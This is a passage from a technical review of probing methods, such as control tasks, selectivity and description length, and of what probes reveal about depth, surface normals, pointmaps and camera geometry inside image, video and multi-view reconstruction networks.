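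Other comparisons from the same study make the forward test look even weaker. An untrained ResNet-50 reached 0.95 and a pretrained one 0.93. A linear probe on the raw pixels, shrunk to 32 by 32, reached 0.995, higher than any network. Each figure stays within its own lane of the drawing, which probably makes its position unusually easy to read. Depth in photographs should be much harder to predict from pixels, but a pixel baseline takes little compute and is worth running.

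A high score on the reverse test can also mislead. On 3D Shapes, a set of simple rendered objects, the reverse R² was 0.11 for pretrained DINOv3-B/16, 0.67 for the untrained version and 0.84 for raw pixels. The untrained activations varied in only a few directions, and simple factors such as colour and size accounted for most of that variation. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore treat high scores as necessary but not sufficient evidence of a linear world model.

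Their definition is stricter than most depth research needs. A general image encoder also has to represent colour, category and much else, so depth may take up a small part of the activations and still be important to a later layer. They don't expect pretrained encoders to meet the definition either. The more practical concern is their untested prediction that interventions along probed directions in low-scoring networks will work on familiar images but work less well on unfamiliar ones.

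### Control tasks and selectivity

Comparison with an untrained network tests what the activations contribute to a probe's accuracy, and Hewitt and Liang devised *control tasks* to test what the probe itself contributes. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label, drawn with the same frequencies as the real labels, and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be labelled a verb. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

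A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on real labels and 71.2% on random ones. The gap between the two, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. It was 0.1 points more accurate on real labels but much better at memorising random ones. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes, didn't reliably raise selectivity. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised it to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

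In a control task, each word must keep the same random label wherever it occurs. If every occurrence had its own random label, no probe could beat chance on unseen text, and the control would be uninformative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* leaves out this requirement when it describes a control task as random labels assigned to inputs.

Image patches don't come from a vocabulary, so a spatial control task needs something other than word identity for the probe to memorise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) suggests a template. It tests probes that predict whether patching a hidden state into a language model will succeed, which happens more often with states from early in the chain. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes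 beat the shuffled control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B. On this scale, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

For depth, the first control would give each of the 196 grid places a random depth that stays the same in every photograph. Even a linear probe may do well at this, because 768 weights are more than enough to fit 196 values if position is easy to read. A high control score would reflect how readable position is more than the probe's capacity. The shuffled control would swap depths between photographs at the same grid place. The probe could then score no higher on unseen scenes than the position averages do, which is 45% in the invented example, so any higher score on real labels must come from the picture.

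In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues object that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorising, which is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Its prompt-based method scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. A lookup is easier when the activations clearly identify each word, so selectivity depends on the network as well as the probe.

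### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In their online version, sender and receiver first share a small block of labels at full cost. Both train the same probe on that block, use its predictions to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With *K* possible labels and *t* examples in the first block, the total is

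L = t log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label)

where the sum runs over all later examples, and *p* comes from the probe trained on the blocks before them.

Suppose 1,000 tokens are each labeled with one of eight depth bins, so each label takes 3 bits to encode without a probe. The first 100 labels take 300 bits. If the next 300 take 2 bits each and the last 600 take 1 bit each, the total is 1,500 bits instead of 3,000. If a probe on another network needed far more examples to reach the same final accuracy, the early blocks would compress poorly and the total would be higher. For spatial data, each block should consist of whole scenes, for the same reason that test sets should.

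Description length can distinguish real labels from random ones when accuracy does not. On ELMo's input layer, a nonlinear probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random labels took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones 173. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight, but description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten. Voita and Titov also measured the complexity of the probe itself with a method that removes unneeded units. After this pruning, the later layers of the probe had 33 and 49 units for real labels, compared with 214 and 137 for random ones.

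A short description length does not rule out the position shortcut, because a probe can learn from very few examples that the bottom of the picture is near. The remedy is to give both probes the position and compare their description lengths, which Hewitt and colleagues note is possible.

### How powerful should a probe be?

Pimentel and colleagues challenge the whole practice of restraining probes. They define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, which is how much knowing the activations *R* reduces uncertainty about a property *T*:

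I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Any probe's average loss is at least H(T | R), so every probe gives a lower bound on the information R carries about T, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. On this view, a probe learning a task is no different from the activations encoding it, and researchers should use the best probe they can train.

The same reasoning implies that a perfect probe would get the same score on every layer of every network that gives no two photographs identical activations. Processing can't add information, so the activations contain no more about depth than the photograph does, and because they differ for every photograph, they also contain no less. We would therefore learn only about the photographs from probing, not about the networks. The proof ignores the limited precision of stored numbers, and real probes are far from perfect. When Pimentel and colleagues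 compared the language model BERT with simple word vectors in eleven languages, BERT appeared to contain less information about parts of speech than the word vectors in six of them, which their theory rules out. They attribute this to the difficulty of training probes on limited data, and conclude that research should concentrate on how easily information can be extracted.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) measures information relative to a chosen family of predictors. Under this measure, computation can create usable information. For example, an encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but a reader without the key can't use it, and decrypting the message makes it usable. The measure becomes mutual information when the predictors are unlimited, and R² under suitable limits.

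Hewitt and colleagues use this to answer Pimentel's group, arguing that probing was never meant to estimate mutual information. Choosing linear probes amounts to a hypothesis about how a network stores a property, and the score tests that hypothesis. This seems to explain the purpose of probing depth better, since later layers are also limited in how they can read the stream. But how easily a property can be extracted from a network is informative only when compared with how easily it can be extracted from the input. In the drawn scenes above, DINOv3 made the figures' positions slightly harder to extract with a linear formula than they were in the pixels.

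Nonlinear probes can be useful because a network need not store a property linearly, as El Banani and colleagues point out. The network's later layers are also nonlinear, so a linear probe could miss depth that the network stores and uses. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, nonlinear probes were better at finding which word another depends on. With default settings, a probe with two hidden layers reached 93.9% accuracy, compared with 89.0% for a simpler probe. The choice between linear and nonlinear probes also arises with pointmaps in reconstruction networks.

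However, a nonlinear probe may compute the property itself from other information. Hewitt and Liang's nonlinear probe often labelled names ending in "s", such as "Systems", as plural, perhaps because it combined separate signs of plurality and of being a name. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the nonlinear probe made fewer mistakes overall. That defends it well as a classifier, but doesn't settle whether the network or the probe combined these signs. Nonlinear probes can also overfit. Sanghavi takes the nonlinear probe's worse result as evidence that depth is mainly encoded linearly, but an overfitted probe can't show that nonlinear information is absent.

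*Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends reporting accuracy across a range of probe complexities instead of choosing one. If that is impractical, the choice of probe should depend on the claim. Showing that depth lies along a particular direction requires a linear probe, but concluding that a network lacks depth information requires having tried a strong probe with plenty of data. In either case, the position baseline and the untrained network need the same kind of probe as the trained network.

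### Projections that nobody trains

*Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (Chandrasekhar and Melnyk, 2026) uses 256 fixed random directions, drawn before training begins, instead of fitting a probe to each checkpoint. The reading for an activation *h* along direction *a* is the dot product a·h. The strict version also removes the part of each activation and each direction that the network's final layer can read, so the training loss can't depend directly on what remains. If the readings become more closely related to some property during training, the representation must have changed, because the directions are fixed.

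One experiment used a network based on DSINE, a surface-normal estimator. The network was trained on NYUv2 and measured at its last 128-number activation. The property tested was the size of the finished network's error at each pixel, or how difficult the pixel would turn out to be, rather than the normal itself. The test of one direction sorted its readings into 20 bins, took the average error in each bin on 327 images, and used those averages to predict the errors on 327 others.

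During training, the network's average angular error fell from 75.6° to 19.2°. The R² for predicting difficulty from a single direction rose from 0.028 to 0.064 on average, and from 0.017 to 0.052 in the strict version. The R² of a trained ridge probe, refitted at each stage, rose from 0.097 to 0.190. In an image classifier, the trained probe's R² rose from 0.005 to 0.189, while the R² for the fixed directions stayed near zero.

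A fixed direction can't memorise labels, so the concern behind control tasks doesn't apply. But it is a weak test of whether a network encodes a property, since the information may lie along a direction that isn't close to any of the random ones. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk present the method as a complement to trained probes. The same procedure could use depth instead of difficulty, but it would still need the position baseline, because a random direction can pick up a token's position in the image as easily as any other property.

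## What probes have found in image and video models

El Banani and colleagues set the pattern for later work on what image networks encode about 3D. They froze 26 released checkpoints and trained the same kind of nonlinear probe on each, once for depth and once for surface normals. The networks had learned in very different ways, which made it possible to compare kinds of training. These are the results for eight of them, on the indoor photographs of NYUv2 and the single objects of NAVI:

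| Network | Learned from | Depth RMSE, NYUv2 (m) | Normals within 11.25°, NYUv2 | Normals within 11.25°, NAVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | unlabelled images | 0.331 | 62.0% | 47.6% |
| DeiT III | class labels | 0.424 | 39.6% | 26.9% |
| Stable Diffusion | generating images from captions | 0.480 | 58.3% | 40.3% |
| MiDaS | depth labels | 0.530 | 49.6% | 39.9% |
| SAM | object outlines | 0.567 | 46.4% | 36.7% |
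| MAE | filling in hidden image patches | 0.660 | 44.6% | 30.3% |
| SigLIP | matching images to captions | 0.719 | 30.7% | 21.5% |
| CLIP | matching images to captions | 0.945 | 28.9% | 17.0% |

Most of these networks encode a good deal about visible surfaces, although only MiDaS was trained with depth labels. MiDaS did worse than DINOv2 despite having a larger transformer, possibly because it finishes computing depth in its output head, which the probe doesn't read.

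The study had no position-only baseline and no untrained network. CLIP can partly serve as the position-only baseline, because a probe on CLIP can also use whatever position information its activations keep. DINOv2's error is about a third of CLIP's, so DINOv2 almost certainly supplies more than position information. It is unclear whether CLIP does too. El Banani and colleagues thought CLIP's depth predictions mostly reflected rough rules such as "floor pixels are close", which a position-only baseline would have tested.

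The two networks trained to match images to captions came last, but caption training doesn't fully explain their results. CLIP training on the same caption dataset gave a depth error of 0.529 metres with a ConvNeXt (a convolutional design) and 0.935 metres with a transformer. Among networks trained on class labels, however, the ConvNeXt did worse than the transformer, so it isn't better at depth in general. The checkpoints also differ in training data and recipe, so the table can't isolate the effect of any one kind of training.

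Networks that did well on depth also did well on surface normals, with correlations above 0.82 between all the single-image scores. Within a single network, DINOv2, the correlation between depth and normal errors on NYUv2 was much weaker, at 0.37 across images and 0.13 across pixels, so a good depth estimate at a pixel is weak evidence that the normal estimate there is accurate too.

### Matching a point across views

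Depth and normals are predicted from one photograph at a time. El Banani and colleagues tested whether activations stay consistent when the camera moves. Without training a probe, they matched each location in one photograph of an object or room to the location with the most similar activation in another photograph of it. They kept the 1,000 most distinctive matches and counted how many were correct.

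On NAVI objects, DINOv2's last layer got 90.6% of matches right when the views were less than 30° apart and 32.0% when they were 90° to 120° apart. Stable Diffusion, at its best layer, fell from 91.2% to 11.1%. Some decline is inevitable because distant views share less of the surface, but Stable Diffusion declined much more than DINOv2 from a similar starting accuracy. In rooms, every network did badly at wide angles, and even the best, MiDaS, got only 14.3% of matches right when the views were more than 60° apart.

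El Banani and colleagues conclude that the networks are consistent within a view but not in 3D. The matching test can't fully support this conclusion, because an activation that encodes distance from the camera has to change when the camera moves closer. That change lowers the network's score in nearest-neighbour matching, but a trained probe could learn to ignore it.

### DINOv3 and the best layer for depth

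Later image encoders made depth easier to read. The developers of DINOv3 trained a linear probe on the last layer of their largest network and of seven others, with the same number of image patches for each. KITTI consists of driving scenes with depths of up to 80 metres, so its errors are larger than NYUv2's:

| Network | Learned from | RMSE, NYUv2 (m) | RMSE, KITTI (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | unlabelled images | 0.309 | 2.346 |
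| AM-RADIOv2.5 | imitating DINOv2, CLIP and others | 0.340 | 2.918 |
| PEspatial | imitating SAM 2 and PEcore | 0.362 | 3.082 |
| DINOv2 | unlabelled images | 0.372 | 2.624 |
| Franca | unlabelled images | 0.445 | 3.140 |
| Web-DINO | unlabelled images | 0.466 | 3.158 |
| SigLIP 2 | images and captions | 0.494 | 3.273 |
| PEcore | images and captions | 0.590 | 4.119 |

Part of DINOv3's lead comes from a change in training. Size alone doesn't explain the lead, since Web-DINO also has 7 billion parameters. During long training runs, the activations of individual image patches became less distinct even as classification improved. DINOv3 therefore adds a loss that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the network. In a separate comparison, adding this loss cut the NYUv2 depth error by about 8% and left classification accuracy almost unchanged.

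These results also lack a position baseline and an untrained network for comparison. They are hard to compare with the 2024 figures because the choice of probe affects the error so much. The Large version of DINOv2 has an error of 0.394 metres with the linear probe, but El Banani and colleagues got 0.309 from a DINOv2 of the same size with their nonlinear probe. That difference of 0.085 metres is about twice the improvement from DINOv2 to DINOv3 at that size with the linear probe (0.394 to 0.352). Image resolution and probe training also differed, so the probe's design may not account for the whole difference.

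Wang and colleagues report that regressions predict scene depth better from later layers of DINOv3-L, but they scored these regressions without held-out tokens. Their second analysis of the same 100 NYUv2 photographs avoids that problem because it doesn't fit a model. For each layer, they averaged the tokens of each photograph and checked whether photographs with dissimilar averages also had dissimilar depth maps. The agreement was stronger in later layers. But kitchens tend to resemble other kitchens in both appearance and layout, so a network that encoded only the type of room could produce the same trend.

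Wang and colleagues built a depth estimator on DINOv3-L that normally reads four evenly spaced layers. Giving it four copies of the last layer instead lowered its error on unseen KITTI images from 1.794 to 1.743 metres. Because training the estimator also updated DINOv3's weights, this shows that the last layer is a good starting point for depth, but not that the frozen layer holds the most depth information. Depth probes on the frozen 40-layer version did best slightly before the end, so the evidence favours late layers over early ones but doesn't settle whether the last few add anything.

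### Normals in a shared frame

A network can predict normals well in every photograph without representing a single consistent scene. Suppose a camera photographs a wall head-on, so that the wall's normal is (0, 0, −1) in the camera's frame. If the camera turns 30° to the right and takes another photograph, the wall's normal in the new frame is (0.5, 0, −0.87). A network that processes the photographs separately can predict both normals correctly from the slant visible in each. The test doesn't require it to identify the wall as the same one in both photographs or to estimate how far the camera turned.

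Segre, Hirschorn and Avidan (2025) set a stricter test in *Multi-View Foundation Models*. Their probe must predict every surface normal in the first camera's frame, so the correct answer for the wall is (0, 0, −1) in both photographs. To get the second photograph right, the probe needs the camera's 30° rotation as well as the wall's slant. The probe uses attention across the views, and the underlying network stays frozen.

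On NAVI objects, the small version of DINOv2 had an error of 56.0° in this test, while the larger Base version had an error of 25.3° in the single-view test of El Banani and colleagues. The probes and network sizes differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the shared frame, because DINOv2 does not compare photographs and the probe has to compute the rotation.

Segre and colleagues also tested a modified DINOv2. They added a new layer after each existing layer to let image patches attend to patches of the other photographs, then trained the modified model to give matching points similar activations. Its error was 32.2°. Three earlier methods, which also train for consistency but process each photograph alone, had errors between 51.0° and 54.8°.

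The comparison is less conclusive than it looks, because the normals test appears to use the version of the modified network that receives camera poses as input. Multiplying single-view normals by the camera rotation converts them to the shared frame, so the stricter test is no harder than the easier one when the poses are known. A fair test would give the probe on ordinary DINOv2 the same poses, or take them away from the modified network. The version without poses matched points nearly as well, with an error of 0.026 of the image size compared with 0.025, but matching doesn't require the rotation, so this result doesn't show how well that version would do on normals.

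### Video models

A video shows a scene from many positions, so a network that learns to predict or generate video might learn to represent the scene in a shared coordinate frame without 3D labels. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* on four video generators (WAN2.1-14B, Open-Sora 2.0, CogVideoX and Aether) and on V-JEPA, a video encoder trained without labels. For each generator, they added noise to a video, ran one denoising step and recorded the activations of a middle layer.

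The probe is a small transformer. It receives the activations of four frames, passes them through four blocks of attention within and across frames, and predicts depth, the camera's pose at each frame, and a pointmap in the first frame's coordinates. Two other networks, DINOv2 and Fast3R, serve as controls. DINOv2 processes each frame separately, so the probe has to connect the frames itself. Fast3R is a reconstruction network trained to output pointmaps.

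The test videos came from CO3Dv2, in which a camera circles an object, and DL3DV, which contains large, cluttered scenes. Point errors are in normalised units multiplied by ten. The pose score combines how accurately rotation and direction of movement are predicted at all error tolerances up to 30°, and a perfect score is 1.

| Network | Point error, objects | Point error, scenes | Depth error, scenes | Pose score, scenes |
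|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAN2.1-14B | 0.284 | 1.051 | 0.323 | 0.660 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 0.391 | 1.306 | 0.445 | 0.607 |
| Fast3R | 0.262 | 1.379 | 0.514 | 0.637 |
| Aether | 0.501 | 1.566 | 0.574 | 0.527 |
| V-JEPA | 0.439 | 1.576 | 0.613 | 0.558 |
| CogVideoX | 0.485 | 1.748 | 0.608 | 0.486 |
| DINOv2 | 0.559 | 2.814 | 0.534 | 0.245 |

WAN2.1-14B beat Fast3R on scenes and came close to it on objects. Fast3R had trained on CO3Dv2 but not on DL3DV, which may explain why it led only on objects. DINOv2 had a lower depth error on scenes than three of the video models but was far worse at placing points in a shared frame and finding the camera's pose. Huang and colleagues attribute these weaker results to DINOv2 not exchanging information over time.

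That explanation is plausible, but the video models also processed whole clips, so their activations for the four chosen frames could include information from the frames in between, which the DINOv2 probe never received. Running the video models on only the four frames, or giving the DINOv2 probe more frames, would distinguish between the two explanations.

Because the probe uses attention across frames, it can do some of the reconstruction itself. Huang and colleagues repeated the scene test on four of the networks with a probe half as wide. The networks ranked in the same order, but WAN's point error rose by 25% and Fast3R's by 12%, so WAN's lead depends partly on a capable probe. The study did not include an untrained video network for comparison.

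VGGT produced the labels using every frame of each video. VGGT starts from DINOv2's weights, so any bias in its labels would probably favour DINOv2, but DINOv2 still came last.

Training a generator on 3D data had mixed effects. Aether, a version of CogVideoX trained further on 3D tasks, mostly in large synthetic scenes, did better than CogVideoX on DL3DV but slightly worse on objects. Increasing model size also had mixed effects. WAN's point error was 23% lower at 14 billion parameters than at 1.3 billion, though the larger model also had better training data. CogVideoX was 2% worse at 5 billion parameters than at 2 billion.

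Huang and colleagues also compared the probe's results with nearest-neighbour matching across views. DINOv2 was especially good at matching but poor at reconstruction. At similar reconstruction error, the video generators matched points less well than V-JEPA, Fast3R or DINOv2, perhaps because the added noise differs from frame to frame. Poor matching is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks 3D information, which particularly limits El Banani and colleagues' conclusion about Stable Diffusion.

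### Object identity

A network that encodes categories well may still be poor at recognising particular objects, as the DINOv3 comparison shows. With linear probes, PEcore classified 89.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly, SigLIP 2 89.1% and DINOv3 88.4%. The comparison also tested recognition of particular landmarks, without a probe, by ranking photographs by the similarity of their summary tokens. On the hard version of the Oxford buildings test, DINOv3 scored 60.7 out of 100, PEcore 32.7 and SigLIP 2 25.1.

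The two networks that were worse at recognising particular buildings also had much higher depth errors. The classification probe reads a summary of the whole image, while the depth probe reads individual image patches, so these results don't show that encoding categories does little for depth. Categories are also harder to predict from PEcore's patches than from DINOv3's, with scores of 38.9 and 55.9 respectively on the ADE20k segmentation test. PEcore's high depth error could therefore come from weak patch activations in general. None of these comparisons included an untrained network.

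Recognising the same part of an object from another angle is harder still. El Banani and colleagues used Stable Diffusion's activations to match labelled points between photographs of different chairs. The matches were accurate when the viewpoints were similar. With very different viewpoints, legs still matched legs and seat corners still matched seat corners, but often the wrong ones. A leg on the right of one picture tended to match whichever leg was on the right of the other. On aeroplanes, the matches confused the left and right stabilisers but not the single vertical one. The activations apparently combine the type of part with its position in the picture, so they don't reliably distinguish parts of the same type when the viewpoint changes a lot.

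The layer that is best for identity isn't always best for geometry. These are the percentages of correct matches for the 12-layer version of DINOv2 in the same study:

| Test | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same part, different objects of one category | 10.3 | 28.0 | 46.7 | 56.8 |
| Same point on an object, views 0–30° apart | 79.4 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
| Same point on an object, views 90–120° apart | 12.3 | 14.9 | 20.5 | 32.0 |
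| Same point in a room, views 0–15° apart | 25.4 | 47.1 | 37.6 | 37.0 |
| Same point in a room, views 60–180° apart | 4.9 | 8.4 | 7.5 | 11.2 |

The last layer works best for matching parts by type. For matching the same surface across nearby views, a middle layer is better, probably because it keeps more local detail. For distant views, the last layer is best again. The surface may look so different that the type of part is the most useful clue left. If so, the scores for distant views partly measure recognition of part type rather than geometry.

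This order doesn't hold for every network. In DeiT III, accuracy at matching parts by type peaked at 36.8% at layer 6 and fell to 16.1% at layer 12. DeiT III was trained to assign one label to a whole image, so information about parts may be of little use in its last layers. Probing for identity and geometry therefore requires a separate layer search for each property in each network.

Training a model to encode geometry better can weaken its category information, though not by much if the training penalises drift from the original activations. With such a penalty, Segre and colleagues' modified DINOv2 cut the error in matching points across views from 0.103 to 0.025 of the image size, while its accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs by their nearest neighbours fell from 62.5% to 58.0%. Without the penalty, the matching error fell further, to 0.020, but the similarity to the original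 activations was 0.11 instead of 0.94.

None of these tests isolates the hardest case, two identical chairs in one room photographed from opposite sides. The chairs share a category and appearance, and their left-to-right order reverses between the photographs. To match each chair with itself across the photographs, a probe would need information about where the chairs stand in the room.

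## Probing networks that reconstruct scenes from several views

Unlike DINOv2, a multi-view transformer exchanges information between photographs, so probes at successive layers can show where in the network the views are combined into a single scene. Gaubil and colleagues probed DUSt3R this way with two photographs of similar chairs from nearly opposite sides. The points decoded from the two photographs didn't line up early in the network, and did so only after several blocks. For two overlapping photographs of a fire hydrant, the rotation between the views was already correct after the first block.

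### A pointmap at every layer

Gaubil and colleagues trained a separate probe at each point where a layer adds its output to the residual stream, or three per DUSt3R decoder block. Each probe is a five-layer network that takes the activation of one token and outputs the pointmap for that image patch, in the first camera's coordinates. They preferred pointmaps to depth maps because a pointmap puts both views on the same scale. They trained the probes on 100,000 rendered images of indoor scenes from the Habitat-Matterport 3D dataset (HM3D) and tested them on pairs from other HM3D scenes. The first version of the study covered only DUSt3R, and a revised version adds VGGT and Depth Anything 3.

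A probe with access to both photographs could do much of the reconstruction itself, but a probe that reads a single token can't, because one patch of bare wall doesn't reveal how far the camera has moved. If the single-token probe places a patch from the second photograph correctly, either attention has already brought the necessary information to that token, or the probe is relying on the camera movements typical of its training pairs. The probe's error at the decoder's input, before information from the two photographs has been combined, shows how accurate it can be using those typical movements alone.

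The study measures three errors. For a predicted point *X* and a true point *X̄*, the *pointmap error* is

e_point = ‖X − X̄‖ / ‖X̄‖

averaged over pixels, after dividing each pointmap by its average distance from the origin so that overall scale doesn't count. The *aligned error*, e_proc, comes from rotating and shifting the predicted pointmap to fit the true one as closely as possible, which leaves only mistakes in shape. The *consistency error*, e_mv, compares the two views' predictions for the same physical point, with one prediction standing in for the truth and no rescaling.

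Suppose a network reconstructs the cardboard box and the wall perfectly from the second photograph but doesn't account for the camera's movement of 0.4 metres. It puts the spot on the box at (−0.2, 0, 1) instead of (0.2, 0, 1). Without the rescaling, the pointmap error there is 0.4/1.02 = 0.39. The consistency error is also 0.39 if the first photograph's prediction is right. The aligned error is 0, because shifting the whole pointmap by 0.4 metres corrects it. A low consistency error doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two pointmaps can agree and both be wrong.

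### Gradual refinement

In all three networks, the pointmap error fell over several layers, not just at the output. In DUSt3R, the first photograph's points were already accurate at the encoder's output and changed little afterwards, so most of the later improvement was in the second photograph. DUSt3R came close to its final error within a few blocks. VGGT and Depth Anything 3 were slower, and before their last layer, fewer than 60% of the second photograph's points were within 5% of their final positions.

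Gaubil and colleagues ranked the test pairs by the error of each network's final reconstruction, then compared the fifth with the lowest error (the "easy" pairs) with the fifth with the highest (the "hard" pairs). In every network, the points of the easy pairs came within 5% of their final positions sooner on average. This measures how soon the reconstruction stops changing, rather than how soon it becomes correct. Because the ranking is based on each network's own errors, some of the hard pairs may be ones it never reconstructs correctly.

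Human reaction times, a measure of difficulty from outside the network, give a similar result. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, compared VGGT with more than 300 people on a puzzle with three images. Two images show the same object from different angles, and the task is to pick the one that shows a different object. Without training a probe, the researchers measured how similar the images' tokens were at each of VGGT's 24 layers. They recorded the earliest layer at which the least similar image was the correct answer and stayed correct in all later layers. The later this layer was, the slower the answers it predicted from people.

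On a scale where guessing scores 0, VGGT scored 83.0%, people 78.9% and DINOv2, which VGGT uses as its encoder, 28.5%. Much of VGGT's ability therefore probably comes from its multi-view layers. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because VGGT's score was based on its confidence in its depth estimates and DINOv2's on the similarity of its features.

Refinement isn't steady in every network. *MeRM* (2026) describes a network that reconstructs meshes, which are surfaces made of small polygons. It probes the network's 24-layer encoder in much the same way, with a five-layer probe for each image patch. The error in 3D position fell to 0.083 at layer 14, rose to 0.143 at layer 19 and ended at 0.097. The probes used only 48 scanned objects, so part of the rise may be noise. Another possible reason is that a later stage of the network combines the tokens into a single shape, so the encoder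 may not need to keep each point's position in that point's own token.

### What each kind of layer contributes

With a probe after every addition to the stream, Gaubil and colleagues could credit each change in error to one layer. The share of the total improvement that comes from one type of layer is

share = Σ (error before the layer − error after it) / (error at the start − error at the end)

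where the sum runs over all layers of that type. Cross-view attention accounted for about 70% of the fall in consistency error in all three networks. Single-view attention accounted for nearly all of the fall in aligned error in the views other than the first, and in some cases for more than 100%.

A share above 100% means other layers increased the error. In the first version of the study, single-view attention in DUSt3R lowered the aligned error by 94% of its starting value, while cross-view attention raised it by 11% and the MLPs by 7%. If all three figures are fractions of the same starting error, the net fall is 76%, and single-view attention's share of that fall is 94/76, or 124%.

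The decoded pointmaps suggest that single-view attention corrects distortions introduced by cross-view attention. Cross-view attention mostly moves patches that are visible in both photographs towards their counterparts in the first view, which distorts the second pointmap because other patches stay behind. In one example, a straight wall lost its shape after this step, then became straight again when single-view attention moved the remaining patches to fit. The same pattern appeared in DUSt3R probes trained on another dataset and in VGGT with four views. Disturbing the attention weights harmed consistency far more in cross-view layers than in single-view layers.

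On average, the MLPs raised the error in all three networks, and Gaubil and colleagues found no clear geometric role for them. However, their probe was unlikely to reveal one. Like an MLP, the probe works on one token at a time, and it has five layers. Given the activation that enters an MLP, the probe can probably compute whatever the MLP does, so even a useful MLP might not lower the error.

Retraining is a better test. In small VGGT-style networks trained from scratch, removing the MLPs raised the pointmap error from 0.120 to 0.138 and cut the number of trainable parameters to a third. An attention-only network with about as many parameters as the original reached an error of 0.114, but it had 24 blocks instead of 12, so the extra depth may explain its advantage. At least at this scale, MLPs seem useful but replaceable with more attention layers.

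### The fundamental matrix

Pointmaps mix the shape of the scene with the positions of the cameras. Bratulić and colleagues probed for a quantity that depends only on the cameras. A pixel in the first photograph corresponds to a line of sight, and this line of sight appears in the second photograph as the *epipolar line*. The matching pixel must lie somewhere on it. If x₁ and x₂ are matching pixels written as (column, row, 1), the *epipolar constraint* is

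x₂ᵀ F x₁ = 0,  F = K₂⁻ᵀ [t]ₓ R K₁⁻¹

Here F is the 3×3 *fundamental matrix*. R and t are the rotation and translation between the cameras, and K₁ and K₂ contain their focal lengths. [t]ₓ is the matrix that computes a cross product with t.

For the camera that moves sideways past the cardboard box, with pixels measured from the image centre, F has the rows (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 0), up to an overall factor. The constraint then reduces to

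row in second photograph − row in first photograph = 0

so matching pixels must be in the same row. The spot on the box, which moves from (100, 0) to (−100, 0), satisfies this. So would any other pixel in that row, so the constraint can't test whether a network has the right depth.

The *Sampson error* estimates, in squared pixels, how far a pair of matching points is from satisfying the constraint:

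(x₂ᵀ F x₁)² / (a² + b² + c² + d²)

where (a, b) are the first two entries of F x₁, and (c, d) are the first two entries of Fᵀ x₂. If the second pixel is 3 rows too low in the example, the error is 3²/(1 + 1) = 4.5, with a square root of 2.1 pixels. That is the smallest combined movement that would put the pair right, with each pixel moving 1.5 rows. For other camera arrangements, the formula is an approximation.

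Bratulić and colleagues trained two-layer probes to output the nine entries of the fundamental matrix F, using the Sampson error on true matches as the loss. A true fundamental matrix has rank 2 because all epipolar lines in an image meet at one point, so the smallest of its three singular values is zero. The loss doesn't enforce this, so they also checked the ratio of the smallest singular value to the largest. They treat a ratio below 0.001 as acceptable, and in VGGT it fell to about 0.00025 in the same layers where the Sampson error dropped.

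The rank test adds little when the Sampson error is already low, because a matrix that fits many varied matches must be close to the true one, which has rank 2. The ratio of the smallest to the largest singular value also depends on the units. With a focal length of 500 pixels and raw pixel coordinates, even an arbitrary matrix in place of [t]ₓR would typically give a ratio of around 1/500², so the test is meaningful only in normalised coordinates.

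### Where the fundamental matrix appears

The probes were tested on rendered objects, including categories absent from their training data, and on real photographs. In VGGT and Depth Anything 3, the Sampson error dropped sharply around layers 12 to 14 and kept falling towards the final layers. In DUSt3R, it was already fairly low in the early decoder blocks.

The drop comes just after some attention heads begin to match corresponding patches. In VGGT, this matching starts around layer 10. DUSt3R has such heads from its first decoder block, and its encoder is a likely reason. Gaubil and colleagues trained small multi-view networks on top of two frozen encoders and measured how often the best attention head matched a patch correctly. Accuracy was 40.1% with DINOv2, which VGGT and Depth Anything 3 start from, and 73.9% with DUSt3R's CroCoV2, which was trained on pairs of views.

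None of the three networks was trained to predict the fundamental matrix, and Bratulić and colleagues take this as a sign that geometry emerged by itself. This is less surprising for VGGT, because its camera head computes rotation, translation and field of view from the same camera tokens that the probe reads, and the formula above converts these into F. If the camera head works well, the probe is nearly guaranteed to succeed at the last layer, so the layer where its error drops is more informative.

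Comparing VGGT and Depth Anything 3 by layer number can also mislead. VGGT uses cross-view attention from the start, so a token at layer 12 has been through about twelve rounds of it. In Depth Anything 3, cross-view attention starts at layer 9 and then alternates with single-view attention, so a token at layer 14 has been through only about three rounds.

### Why linear probes struggle with 3D points

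Linear probes for the fundamental matrix showed the same trend over layers as the two-layer probes, but with higher errors and noisier curves. Probe depth mattered more for pointmaps. Gaubil and colleagues found that linear probes produced much less interpretable pointmaps than five-layer probes, and that the linear probes' error fell more slowly over the blocks. Using more than five layers made no difference. These results complicate the search for a direction for 3D position in the activations, and they leave open how much of each point the probe itself computes.

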